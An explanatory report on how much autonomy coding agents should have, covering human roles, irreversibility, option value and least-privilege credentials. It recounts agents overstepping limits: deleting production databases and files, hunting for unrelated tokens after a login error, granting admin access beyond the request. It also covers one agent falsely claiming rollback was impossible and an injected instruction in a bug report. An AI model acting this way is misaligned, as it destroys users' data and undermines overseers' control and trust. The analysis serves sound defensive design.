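# Which actions should stay with people as coding agents gain autonomy

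## What coding agents do and how a person can stay involved

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out software tasks by reading files, editing code and running commands. Earlier programming assistants only suggested the next few lines of code. A coding agent takes a request in ordinary language, such as "find out why the login page fails", and works through it in steps, each depending on the result of the last. Well-known examples include Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. An agent with the right access can also alter a company's database, release a new version of its product or write to its customers. Companies that use agents therefore have to decide which of these actions a person should still carry out or authorize.

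Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026). The figure comes from the Form S-1 that Anthropic filed in October, the prospectus US regulators require before a company sells shares to the public. The average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, a comparison Anthropic repeated in its amended filing of November 2, according to *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (Europa Press, 2026).

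It is easy to read too much into the 90% figure. As Montoro points out, Anthropic did not define "contribution", which could mean a line, an edit or a bundle of changes, and did not state how much of the generated code reaches users without human changes. The figure also covers only the writing of code, not how many releases people authorize. Anthropic says its engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work, but that description doesn't establish how much they can review.

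A person probably can't read everything their coding agents produce. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Anthropic is an extreme case, since it has built its working methods around AI more thoroughly than most companies. But anyone who cannot read everything has to choose what to look at, and it makes sense to focus on the actions where a mistake would do the most harm.

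### The loop

A coding agent consists of a large language model, a set of tools and ordinary software that connects them. The model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file on its own. When its output contains a request to use a tool, for example to run a command, the software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's next input. The model then produces another request, and so on. Anthropic's *Agent loop* describes this cycle for Claude Code, which repeats it until the task is complete.

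Anthropic's user guide *How Claude Code works* uses "fix the failing tests" as its example. The agent might run the tests, read the error messages, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. Nobody writes out this sequence beforehand, and if the second run produces a new error, the next step may involve a file the user had never thought about. A long task can chain dozens of such actions. So agreeing to the task at the start does not mean agreeing to each action, most of which nobody could have listed at that point.

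The loop stops when the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool request. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* points out that this message is often less important than the code the agent has changed on the user's machine. A line such as "I added the file you asked for" marks the end of the agent's turn, but someone who reads only that line has seen a description of the work without checking it.

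Engineers call the software around the model the harness. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of how developers build agents, treats human approval gates as one dimension of harness design, alongside permissions and the isolation of running code. Whether an agent pauses to ask therefore depends largely on the harness's settings. The same model can ask before every command at one company and before hardly any at another. In Claude Code, a user can switch between such modes with a keyboard shortcut.

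An instruction typed into the conversation, such as "do not touch the live database", is a much weaker limit. When a long session approaches the maximum amount of text the model can take in at once, Claude Code replaces the earlier conversation with a summary. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from the beginning of the session may be lost, and advises users to keep lasting rules in a separate file. Jarmak (2026) adds in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that a warning in the prompt removes none of an agent's capabilities, so an agent that could delete the database before the warning can still delete it afterwards.

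### From reading a file to changing a live system

Most code passes through several stages before it affects anyone. Programmers keep a project's files and their full history in a repository. To work on a change without disturbing colleagues, a programmer or an agent creates a branch, which is a separate line of work, and pushes it to the shared server. A pull request then submits the change for review, and a merge adds it to the shared code. The change reaches users only at deployment, which puts the merged code into production, the live system they depend on. Some teams deploy every merge automatically, so when they decide to merge a change, they are also deciding to release it.

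In the early stages, mistakes usually do little harm. An agent can run its code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps errors away from other systems. Reading a file doesn't change it, and Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the user can go back by pressing the Escape key twice. Anthropic says these copies cannot reverse actions on remote systems such as databases and deployments.

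A command's wording is a poor guide to how much damage it can do. A command that deletes a table from a practice copy of a database will delete the same table from the production database if the agent is connected to that instead. Claude Code can run any command that its user could type at the terminal, so the same tool can take both harmless and ruinous actions. The damage an agent can do therefore depends heavily on its credentials, which are the passwords, keys or tokens that let it act on a system.

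In an account republished by the developer Simon Willison (2025), the programmer Steve Yegge describes giving coding agents more and more freedom to see how productive they could become. He gave one agent access to production systems on Google's cloud service, and it promptly wiped a production database password and locked the network. One user's anecdote can't establish how often this happens, but it does show that an agent with credentials for a live system can quickly damage it during a routine session.

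### Five roles for a person

Suppose an agent is tidying a database and finds a table named `old_orders`, which no code seems to use. It is about to delete the table, which takes one short command. A company could give a person any of five roles in that deletion.

Deleting a table could be human-executed, meaning that an engineer runs the command. The agent writes the command and explains the reason for it, but its credential is read-only, so it can't delete the table itself.

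Alternatively, the engineer could approve the deletion. Here the agent holds a credential that permits deletion, and the coding tool displays a permission prompt, which asks the user to allow or refuse one action. The agent deletes the table once the engineer agrees. When everything works, this human-approved deletion is much like a human-executed one, since an engineer sees the command beforehand in both. But if a fault suppresses the prompt, the agent can still delete the table, which it could not do with a read-only credential.

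Approval in this sense means agreement to one particular action. Claude Code lets users list commands that the agent may run without asking, and an engineer who put database commands on that list last month has not approved today's deletion. A refusal also has to have some effect. Jarmak separates advisory review, where a reviewer can record a rejection while the command remains free to run, from an effective gate, where the rejection stops it. (Even a working gate is worth only as much as the attention of the person who operates it.)

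With a veto window, an agent's action goes ahead unless someone cancels it, whereas with approval it waits until someone agrees. For example, an agent might schedule the deletion of a database table for noon tomorrow and notify the engineer, who can cancel it before then. If the engineer is ill and sees no messages, the table is deleted. A veto window requires a delay as well as a way to cancel. Claude Code's user can cancel a running command with the Escape key, but a deletion may well finish before anyone has read what it was.

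With deferred review, the agent deletes the table at once and the engineer reads the session record the next morning. By then it is too late to stop the deletion, but the engineer can still notice the mistake, restore the table if a usable backup exists, and change the agent's permissions to prevent a repeat.

The remaining role is accountability, an identifiable person's duty to explain an action and bear its consequences. In this case it might fall on the head of the database team, who has to tell the finance department why last year's orders are missing. That person may never have seen the command, the prompt or the notification. Someone accountable may also hold any of the other roles, or none of them. Jarmak argues for assigning responsibility only where control exists. On that principle, a company should not blame an engineer for deletions the engineer could not have stopped.

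Companies can describe nearly all of these arrangements as keeping "a human in the loop", so the phrase conveys very little. It can mean that only an engineer can delete the table, or that the agent deletes it and an engineer finds out the next day.

### Ten steps to fix a slow database

For example, an employee at a company that runs an online service might ask a coding agent to find out why the customer database has become slow and fix the problem. The request fits in one sentence, but completing it could take ten steps.

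| Step | What the agent does | What the step touches |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read logs | Reads the live system's records of slow searches | Nothing changes |
| 2. Edit code | Rewrites the part of the program that searches for customers | Files in the agent's working copy |
| 3. Run tests | Runs the project's automated checks | A sandbox |
| 4. Push a branch | Uploads the edited code as a separate line of work | The repository, outside the main shared code |
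| 5. Open a pull request | Proposes the change and describes it | The reviewers' list of pending work |
| 6. Merge | Accepts the change into the shared code | The code that all colleagues build on |
| 7. Change the live table | Restructures the customer table, for instance by adding an index (a lookup structure that speeds up searches) or dropping an old column | The production database |
| 8. Deploy | Puts the merged code into production | The service that customers use |
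| 9. Replace a database key | Issues a new credential for the database and cancels the old one | Every program that logs in with that key |
| 10. Email customers | Sends a message about the slowdown and the repair | Customers' inboxes |

The employee mentioned none of these steps. One agent might open the pull request and leave the rest to the team. Another, with broader credentials and fewer approval prompts, might continue through to the email without pausing, and both would have followed the request as worded.

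The question is which of the ten steps a person should execute, which the agent should run only after a person approves that particular action, and which the agent can run without prior approval. Steps in the last group can still have a veto window or a deferred review, and someone may have to answer for the result of any step.

Four criteria bear on the choice:

- Irreversibility: an action is irreversible if nobody can restore the earlier state at acceptable cost and in time to prevent the harm.
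- Credential scope: the more an agent's credentials allow it to reach, the larger the blast radius, meaning the number of systems and people that a wrong action can harm.
- External effect: some actions affect people or systems outside the team that set the task.
- Accountability: for some actions, an identifiable person must be able to explain what happened and bear the consequences.

How easily an action can be undone doesn't always match how much harm it does. Deleting a scratch file that nobody backed up is irreversible but may harm no one. A wrong price on a public web page takes a minute to correct, but customers may already have ordered at that price.

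## Actions that cannot be undone

The harm from a mistaken deletion depends largely on how hard it is to reverse. Suppose the agent deletes the `old_orders` table, and an engineer can restore it in a morning from the previous night's copy. If only the finance department uses the table, once a quarter, probably nobody will notice. But if the online shop turns out to check it before every refund, refunds will fail all morning, and any records added since the copy was made will be permanently lost.

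Irreversibility is a matter of degree. It depends on how much it costs to restore the earlier state, how long that takes and what stays different afterwards. Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that every loss is in one sense irreversible, because time runs in one direction. Someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon back. A criterion that counted such losses would send every action to a person, so the test has to be whether the earlier state can be restored affordably and quickly enough.

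### Undoing and compensating

Git, the program most teams use to record their code's history, can fully undo a commit, which is one recorded set of changes, by restoring the files to their earlier contents. A shop that has charged a customer twice can only compensate by refunding the money, and the customer may have gone overdrawn in the meantime. Neither undoing nor compensating works once an agent has published a password or deleted the only backup. Changing the password prevents further use, but anyone who has already used it to copy data still has that data.

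Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, divide agents' actions into five degrees and suggest how much freedom to allow at each.

| Degree | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing, since nothing changed | Reading a log | Act without asking |
| Restorable | Writing back a full record of the earlier state | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
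| Compensable | A known further action that reaches an acceptable equivalent at limited cost | Creating a database table, which someone can drop later | Ask, or use a budget agreed beforehand |
| Hard to recover | Help from a person or outside process, or effort with no clear limit | Changing who can log in to a server | Ask each time |
| Irreversible | No remedy exists | Emailing confidential data to customers | Never act autonomously |

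A change is restorable only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, whoever is acting already has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed version. An audit log may meet the first condition but not the other two.

A step's title isn't enough to assign the step a degree. Step 7 of the database repair, changing the live customer table, could mean adding an index, which an engineer can remove later, or dropping an old column, which permanently loses the values in it if nobody has a copy.

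Even people who have studied these degrees closely disagree on how to apply them. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools that agents can call, 333 of them as having no effect and 115 as irreversible. Sufi then rated 148 of the tools with an AI's help, and only 75 ratings matched the labels. Most of the other ratings were higher, partly because of different assumptions about whether outsiders might see a change and who could reverse it. The degrees are useful for discussing recovery, but I don't think a company should set an agent's permissions from the labels alone.

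### The value of waiting

A company that doesn't know whether it needs a database table may have good reason to wait before deleting it. The argument comes from environmental economics. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered irreversible development, such as building on wild land. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) used the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest.

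The usual method in such cases was to replace uncertain future benefits with their average and pick the option that came out ahead. Henry proved that this method leads to irreversible decisions too often, even for someone indifferent to risk, because it leaves out what people may learn later. A planner who leaves the forest standing can still decide to build the road next year, with better information, and loses that choice by felling it now.

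The same reasoning applies to the table. Suppose it costs $100 a month to keep and $50,000 to rebuild, and a month's delay would reveal whether anyone needs it. Let *p* be the chance that someone does.

- Deleting the table now costs $50,000 × *p* on average.
- Waiting costs $100. The company then keeps the table if someone needs it and deletes it otherwise.

If someone does need the table, the company pays for storage from then on whether or not it deletes the table now, so those costs roughly cancel. Deleting now saves money on average only if $50,000 × *p* is less than $100, so the chance of need, *p*, must be below 0.2%, or 1 in 500. At a 5% chance, deleting now costs $2,500 on average.

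An agent that has searched the code and found no mention of a database table might be 95% confident that nobody needs it, but that is not nearly enough confidence to delete the table today.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general form. Let θ stand for whatever the delay will reveal, B for the later benefit of a choice, and E for the average over everything θ might turn out to be. The value of keeping the option open is:

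E[max{B(keep, θ), B(delete, θ)}] − max{E[B(keep, θ)], E[B(delete, θ)]}

The first term is what the company gets if it learns θ and then makes the better choice, and the second is what it gets if it must choose using averages alone. The difference is never negative, because the company can always ignore θ after learning it. For the table, the difference is $50,000 × *p*, as long as deletion is the better choice on averages. The company compares that with the $100 cost of the delay.

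The OECD's *Quasi-option value* stresses that a delay gains nothing if it cannot resolve the uncertainty. If only the annual accounts use the table, a month without activity is weak evidence that nobody needs it. Waiting a full year would cost about $1,200 and raise the threshold to 2.4%.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985) note in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher also assumed that information arrives with time, whatever the decision maker does. In software, a company can often get the information sooner. An engineer can rename the table for an hour to see which programs fail, or ask the finance department, and an agent could do either too. The economic argument supports waiting and investigating, but it supports involving a person only when that person knows something the agent can't find out, such as that the auditors will want the old orders in March.

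Delay can also do irreversible harm. Sunstein gives the example of postponing an oil project for five years, which leaves people without the oil when they would otherwise have had it. Similarly, a faulty program that is corrupting customer records will corrupt more of them while an agent waits for approval to stop it. The reasoning for protecting the unused table would in that case favour stopping the program at once.

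### When the agent is wrong about recovery

The calculation above assumes that someone knows what restoring the table would involve, but an agent may not. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted a production database during a freeze on changes. He said the agent then told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and it worked. An owner who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data.

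It is usually worse for an agent to treat a destructive action as safe than to treat a safe one as destructive. In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine*. The agent had been repairing software for analysing stock-options data, and its tasks included rebuilding a testing environment. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that the agent treated junctions, which are Windows links that look like folders but point elsewhere, as ordinary folders. It followed them into the live files and deleted those. The agent had written the faulty clean-up script itself, according to *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*.

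Git might have brought the files back, but the same two-minute incident also wrecked the project's Git repository, and the file history could not be recovered. The only source is one person's Reddit post, which has since disappeared.

Waghmare and Sufi's degrees probably wouldn't have prevented this, because they are based on what an action does if it succeeds as requested and leave out malfunctions. Clearing out a disposable test folder would have looked harmless.

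Other users have described similar losses. *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* reports that Codex wiped about 240 GB, including a Downloads folder that the user had moved to a second drive. Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it while trying to undo an error, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automated check that blocked an agent inside the company from killing processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of running programs). The check also blocked deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from a handful of striking cases, but they show how an agent can misjudge what can be recovered.

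Whether an action can be undone depends on the environment, including where the links lead, whether a backup exists and who has changed the data since the action. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on changing an agent's task midway, instead treats a task's capacity for rollback as a structural property that the choice of tools determines before the agent starts.

Waghmare and Sufi's experiments count against that view, because the same undo command gave different results depending on what had happened in the meantime:

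- An agent edited a file, and someone else then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the agent's saved copy erased the other person's work in all four versions of the test.
- An agent made a Git commit, and a colleague added another. The command to go back one commit removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place.
- An agent created a database table, and someone added a row. Dropping the table deleted the row, although the database then looked exactly as it had at the start.

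The last result is especially awkward, since a check that only compared the database with its original state would have passed.

A company can reduce such errors by checking the environment before the agent acts. Anthropic's automated check now inspects a repository's current state before a Git command that could discard unsaved work, and records what would be lost. This is better than relying on the agent's account, but it covers only what somebody thought to check.

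### Building in an undo

Engineers can make actions easier to undo. With soft deletion, a database hides a record and erases it only weeks later. Backups keep separate copies. A staged release gives a new version to a small share of users first, so the team can withdraw a faulty version before it reaches most of them. A veto window delays an action so that someone has time to cancel it. A company that does all of this well might let agents perform most actions and ask people only to inspect the results.

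I think this is the best objection to using irreversibility as a reason to keep people involved, as the table example shows. If a tested backup cuts the cost of restoring the table from $50,000 to $500, the acceptable chance of error for deleting it now rises from 0.2% to 20%, before counting the cost of the backup. The agent's 95% confidence would then be enough.

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early argument that people should judge the outcome of an agent's action instead of checking the code beforehand, which they consider harder. They compare this to baking, where tasting the cake tells you more than reading the recipe. They concede that checking the process may be better for an audit report.

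Their system, GoEx, pairs each action with one that reverses it. When an agent calls an outside service, GoEx looks for the reverse call in a stored list and asks a language model to write one if the list has none. That gives no guarantee, as the paper admits, so developers can restrict the agent to actions they have already matched with a reliable reverse. For a database, GoEx offers two methods:

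- The language model writes a reversing command, and GoEx tries out the pair on a small imitation of the database. Other users can keep working, but the reversing command may be wrong.
- The database holds the change as an unfinished transaction until the user accepts it or rolls it back. This gives a real guarantee, but it is slower and other users may have to wait.

GoEx made an early case for undo, but it relies on limiting the damage when an action cannot be undone. For example, a user might let an agent read email but not send it.

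Later systems have more capable recovery mechanisms. Many borrow the saga, a database technique from 1987 that pairs each step of a long task with a compensating step. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) logs an agent's actions. If retries and alternatives can't fix a failure, it runs the compensating steps, starting with those for dependent actions. STRATUS, which *POLAR* (2026) describes in its review of the field, has a dedicated undo agent that keeps a stack of past actions. *Cordon* (2026) wraps agents' work in transactions and reports a median rollback time of 4.17 milliseconds over 15 trials.

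That speed comes from trials that replayed fixed sequences of actions and checked files for leftover changes, so it is little evidence that a payment could be recovered. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, found that rollback was the rarest capability in the systems it covered, and that rollback of outside effects such as payments and deletions was rarer still. The objection is therefore stronger as advice on what to build than as a description of what most companies have. A company that plans to rely on an undo should first test it by restoring something.

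### What still can't be undone

Some actions can't be undone even with all of this engineering, and disclosure is the clearest case. Patil and colleagues give deleting a sent Slack message as an example of undo. Waghmare and Sufi would call a message meant for outsiders irreversible even if the sender can delete it. I think Waghmare and Sufi are right, because neither deleting a message nor restoring a backup can make outsiders forget what they have read.

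Actions that destroy the means of recovery are also hard to make reversible. Examples include deleting the last backup, erasing a repository's history and shortening the period for which a company keeps old copies. Soft deletion only postpones the problem, because a person or program must eventually delete the data permanently. A company that must erase a customer's personal data, for example, can't keep a hidden copy indefinitely as a precaution.

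A reversible change can also become irreversible as other people build on it. Suppose an agent restructures the customer table on Monday and nobody finds the fault until Friday. Monday's backup still exists, but restoring it would discard four days of new orders. Undoing a change is harder when several agents work at once, since reversing one agent's steps may require changes to what the others have done, as *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes. The paper's proposed design requires explicit authorization for any action that no later action can compensate for.

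Restoring a system does not recover lost time. If an agent kills a training job, engineers may be able to restart it from a saved point, but the computing time since that point is lost. A shop can't recover every sale it missed during an outage, even after service is restored.

For actions like these, deferred review comes too late, and a veto window helps only if someone is likely to look before it closes. When the possible loss is large, the company has good reason to have a person approve the action beforehand or carry it out. The interface should also make clear what approval means. The rollback screen in *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate graphical programs, marks the effects it can't reverse so that users don't approve something they wrongly believe they can undo.

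For most other changes, I would rather a company build and test a way to restore the data than add another permission prompt. But the backup has to be stored where the agent can't delete it.

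## Credentials and the reach they give an agent

Whether an agent can delete a backup depends on its credentials. To begin the database repair, the agent only needs to read the records of slow searches. An administrator's password would let it read those records, but also delete every table and every backup stored alongside the tables. The criterion of credential scope is the gap between what a credential permits and what the task needs.

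How far an agent's access exceeds what it needs depends on the task as much as on the credential. *SkillScope* (2026), a study of add-on instructions for agents, counts an action as over-privileged if the user's request doesn't authorize it or the task doesn't need it. By that definition, permission to drop a column from the customer table is reasonable in step 7 of the repair but excessive in step 1. Excess access does no harm until the agent misreads its task or follows instructions an attacker planted in a file.

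### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The standard advice, least privilege, is much older than coding agents. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder proposed that every program and user should have only the "least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This mainly limits the damage from an accident or error. It also makes misuse easier to investigate, because fewer programs have any given permission.

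The principle of separation of privilege is that a lock needing two keys is safer than a lock needing one, provided different people or programs hold the keys. Banks use it for safe-deposit boxes, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open a box.

A program can also cause harm with a permission that it holds for good reason. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare let its compiler write files in the compiler's own directory to record usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system found that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

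Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy. It had authority from both the user and Tymshare, and could not indicate which it was using for a given file. Adding more rules didn't help much, and by the end the conditions for opening a file needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s. Hardy preferred to give the compiler a separate token for each file that both identified the file and permitted writing to it. A user without access to the billing file would have had no token for it to hand over.

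Coding agents have the same weakness. An agent reads text from its user, files and web pages, and usually acts on all of it with one set of credentials. Someone with no access to the customer database could write "delete the old accounts" in a bug report, and an agent with access might carry out the instruction.

### Inheriting an engineer's permissions

The simplest way for an agent to gain reach is to run under the login of the engineer who started it. It can then do anything the engineer can, including things the engineer does rarely and very carefully.

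In December 2025, a system at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, was interrupted for 13 hours after engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes. Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. Four people familiar with the matter described the incident to the Financial Times, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval for the change, as they normally would.

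Employees also described a second outage, involving another Amazon tool. One senior employee said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

In February 2026, Amazon published a reply that blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that only one service had failed, a tool that shows customers their cloud costs, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had inquired about it. Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action, and it called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer had used a role (a named set of permissions) "with broader permissions than expected", and that by default Kiro asks for authorization before taking any action. It is unclear whether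 the engineer had turned those requests off or had agreed to the deletion.

Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Amazon sells Kiro and had set a goal for 80% of its developers to use it weekly, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. The employees were anonymous, and Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* reports that engineers would have preferred outside tools such as Claude.

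The two accounts of the December outage are mostly compatible. The role made the deletion possible, and Kiro selected that action. Amazon argues that a person could have made the same mistake. That is a good reason to narrow the role, whoever uses it, but a weaker reason to think that agents add no risk, because even an agent that makes no more mistakes per action than an engineer will make more in total if it takes many more actions.

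Amazon's remedy fits this reading because it requires peer review for production access, a second key in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense. The Stack points out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access.

### Finding a key in a file

An agent can also use a credential that nobody meant it to have. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations. On April 24, 2026, it had an agent working in its staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The agent came from the coding tool Cursor and ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives the founder's account of what happened next:

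1. The agent ran into a mismatch between credentials.
2. It set out to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems.
3. It searched for a token that would let it do so, and found one in a file unrelated to its task.
4. It sent Railway a single request, which deleted the production database and the backups on the same volume in nine seconds.

The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy, and Crane spent the day helping firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. For more than 30 hours, nobody at PocketOS knew that the deletion could be reversed. Railway later recovered the data, and its chief executive told ABC News that this took 30 minutes once he had connected with Crane, as Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent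 from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

Crane and Railway describe the token differently. Crane says PocketOS created it to add and remove web addresses and did not know it could delete a database. He complains that Railway's tokens cannot be restricted, so "every token is effectively root", meaning all-powerful. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, lists four levels of access and says this token had the broadest, covering everything in a customer's account. Narrower tokens existed, but Railway concedes that "the flow didn't make it obvious which one to pick".

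Crane and Railway are probably describing the same token, Crane by its purpose and Railway by its permissions. Each is partly right about whether PocketOS could have had a narrower one. Railway did offer tokens limited to a single project and environment, and one limited to staging should have protected the production database. But the only option Abdelwahab lists for limiting a token to one kind of operation is a sign-in system for third-party apps. A token for managing the live service's web addresses might therefore still have been able to delete that service's data.

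Railway's chief executive also said the customer's AI had been "granted" a fully permissioned token, but Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) describes a long-lived token that the agent found on a developer's machine.

At least one other agent has searched for credentials, as PocketOS's did. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an internal case in which an agent hit a login error and began searching settings files for other tokens. Claude Code's automated check now blocks this behaviour by default.

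PocketOS had also given its agent written safety rules. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken. That list is weak evidence of why it acted, because a model can generate a plausible explanation after the fact. One rule it quoted prohibited destructive Git commands unless the user asked for them, but as worded, that rule did not cover deleting a volume at a hosting company.

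Saltzer and Schroeder anticipated this problem and recommended starting from no access and listing what to permit. They preferred this because a mistake in that list usually blocks something legitimate, which people notice quickly, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through, perhaps unnoticed. A better-worded rule might have stopped PocketOS's agent, but Crane rightly calls such instructions "advisory, not enforcing". If the agent had been using a read-only token, Railway's server would have refused the deletion.

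### Steps that widen access

Agents sometimes set up access for other people and programs, and they can grant far more than anyone asked for. Someone at Anthropic asked Claude to provide read-only access to billing information, but Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control over the account. Anthropic reports that its automated check detected the mismatch and blocked the change.

A test of irreversibility would probably miss the granting of a role, because an administrator can withdraw the role in a minute. But whoever holds it in the meantime can delete the backups or copy the customer records.

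Saltzer and Schroeder explain that checking a user's current permissions isn't enough to tell whether the user can get at a file, because the user may be able to change the file's permissions or change who is allowed to change them. In the same way, an agent that can edit its own permissions effectively has every permission it could give itself, so careful limits on its other actions do very little to restrict it.

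Four kinds of step should stay with people for this reason:

- **Granting permissions.** This includes giving a role to a colleague, a program or another agent.
- **Creating long-lived keys.** A key that outlasts its task can turn up in a file months later, as PocketOS's did.
- **Turning off logs.** Someone can switch them on again, but nobody can recover the entries for the hours in between, which may be the only record of what an agent did.
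- **Changing the agent's own limits.** Examples are its list of permitted commands and the settings of any automated check on its actions.

A permission prompt is a poor safeguard here because the agent would already hold a credential that can grant roles. It is safer for the agent to write out the exact change and for an engineer to make it. A large company could instead keep the credential in a separate service that acts only after an engineer approves the change.

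An ordinary program, rather than a person, can issue tokens that expire within the hour, as long as people set the program's rules and the agent can't edit them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly proposes that an agent's access should adjust as its task changes, but that any escalation should need explicit authorization.

Taking access away is harder to classify. A company wants to cancel a leaked key within seconds, and waiting for an engineer to wake up could cause harm. But cancelling the database key in step 9 of the repair would lock out every program that still uses it. A team can decide in advance which keys an agent may cancel in an emergency.

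### Giving an agent less to hold

One remedy is to give each agent its own account, separate from the engineer's. The company can then give the agent fewer permissions than the engineer has and cut off its access without locking the engineer out. The logs also show which of them acted.

Standards for agent identity are still being developed. In February, the US standards agency NIST published a draft from its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, titled *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). In October it was still adding to a series of posts on the subject, with Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). An agent with its own identity can still reach more than its task requires if its account has administrator permissions. The Singapore Consensus advises developers to tie permissions to the current task rather than to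 a persistent agent identity.

Short-lived tokens protect against forgotten keys, because an agent that finds one after it expires can't use it. Railway now recommends connecting AI tools through a browser login, where the user selects the projects the tool may reach. This method uses short-lived tokens and leaves none on the user's disk. An agent can still do damage while a token is valid, though, and PocketOS's agent needed only nine seconds.

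A read-only role prevents an agent from making changes, but an agent that can read customer records may still be able to send them elsewhere.

People should keep the most powerful keys where the agent cannot read them. An engineer who stores an administrator's key in a file on a laptop, and runs an agent there with full access to the laptop's files, has in practice given the agent the key.

For parts of the database repair, a company might combine these remedies as follows.

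| Part of the repair | Credential the agent gets | What a mistake could still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Read the logs | Read-only access to the logs | The privacy of whatever the logs contain |
| Push the edited code | Write access to one branch | A branch that nobody has merged |
| Add an index to the live table | Permission to alter that table, for one hour | The customer table and the programs that use it |
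| Replace the database key | None, because an engineer does it | Only what the engineer gets wrong |

The third row still allows serious damage, since permission to alter a table may also cover dropping its columns. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) suggests further limits, including limits on the details of each request, the data returned and the authority an agent passes to any sub-agent. For example, a company could let the agent call one prepared command that only adds an index.

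### The cost of narrow credentials

An obvious objection to these restrictions is that they take too much work. Anthropic calls running an agent in a sandbox "safe but high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a code-hosting service. A token that could only read one repository would have prevented an attack on the assistant. But the user's next task, fixing a failing build, requires write access, and the task after that may need another repository. Many people will respond to constant refusals by creating one token that can do everything.

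Saltzer and Schroeder made ease of use one of their design principles. PocketOS's token illustrates why, since the easiest way to create a token at Railway produced the kind with the broadest access.

It can also be unclear which minimal set of permissions to give an agent for a task. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permissions that Microsoft and Google publish for programs that use their services. About 30% to 33% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to data such as email and files, had more than one minimal set, and the competing sets always authorized different operations. For Google, the share was 3.2%. Someone has to judge which set to grant, because Microsoft's own scale isn't a reliable guide. It gives the same level to a permission that reaches 11 endpoints (the addresses a program can call) and one that reaches 355. Any of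 the minimal sets still gives an agent less unneeded access than an administrator's key would.

Automation could take over much of the work of setting permissions for each task. Companies gave employees broad, job-based roles because nobody could reissue their permissions for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so a program can work out the permissions when someone assigns it. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tested this approach and found it feasible, though not yet ready to deploy. The paper argues that an agent cannot misuse a credential it never received, however capable it becomes. That protects a system only if the agent cannot find another credential, and PocketOS's agent found one. Task descriptions can also be ambiguous, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a manipulated prompt could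 request broader access than the user intended.

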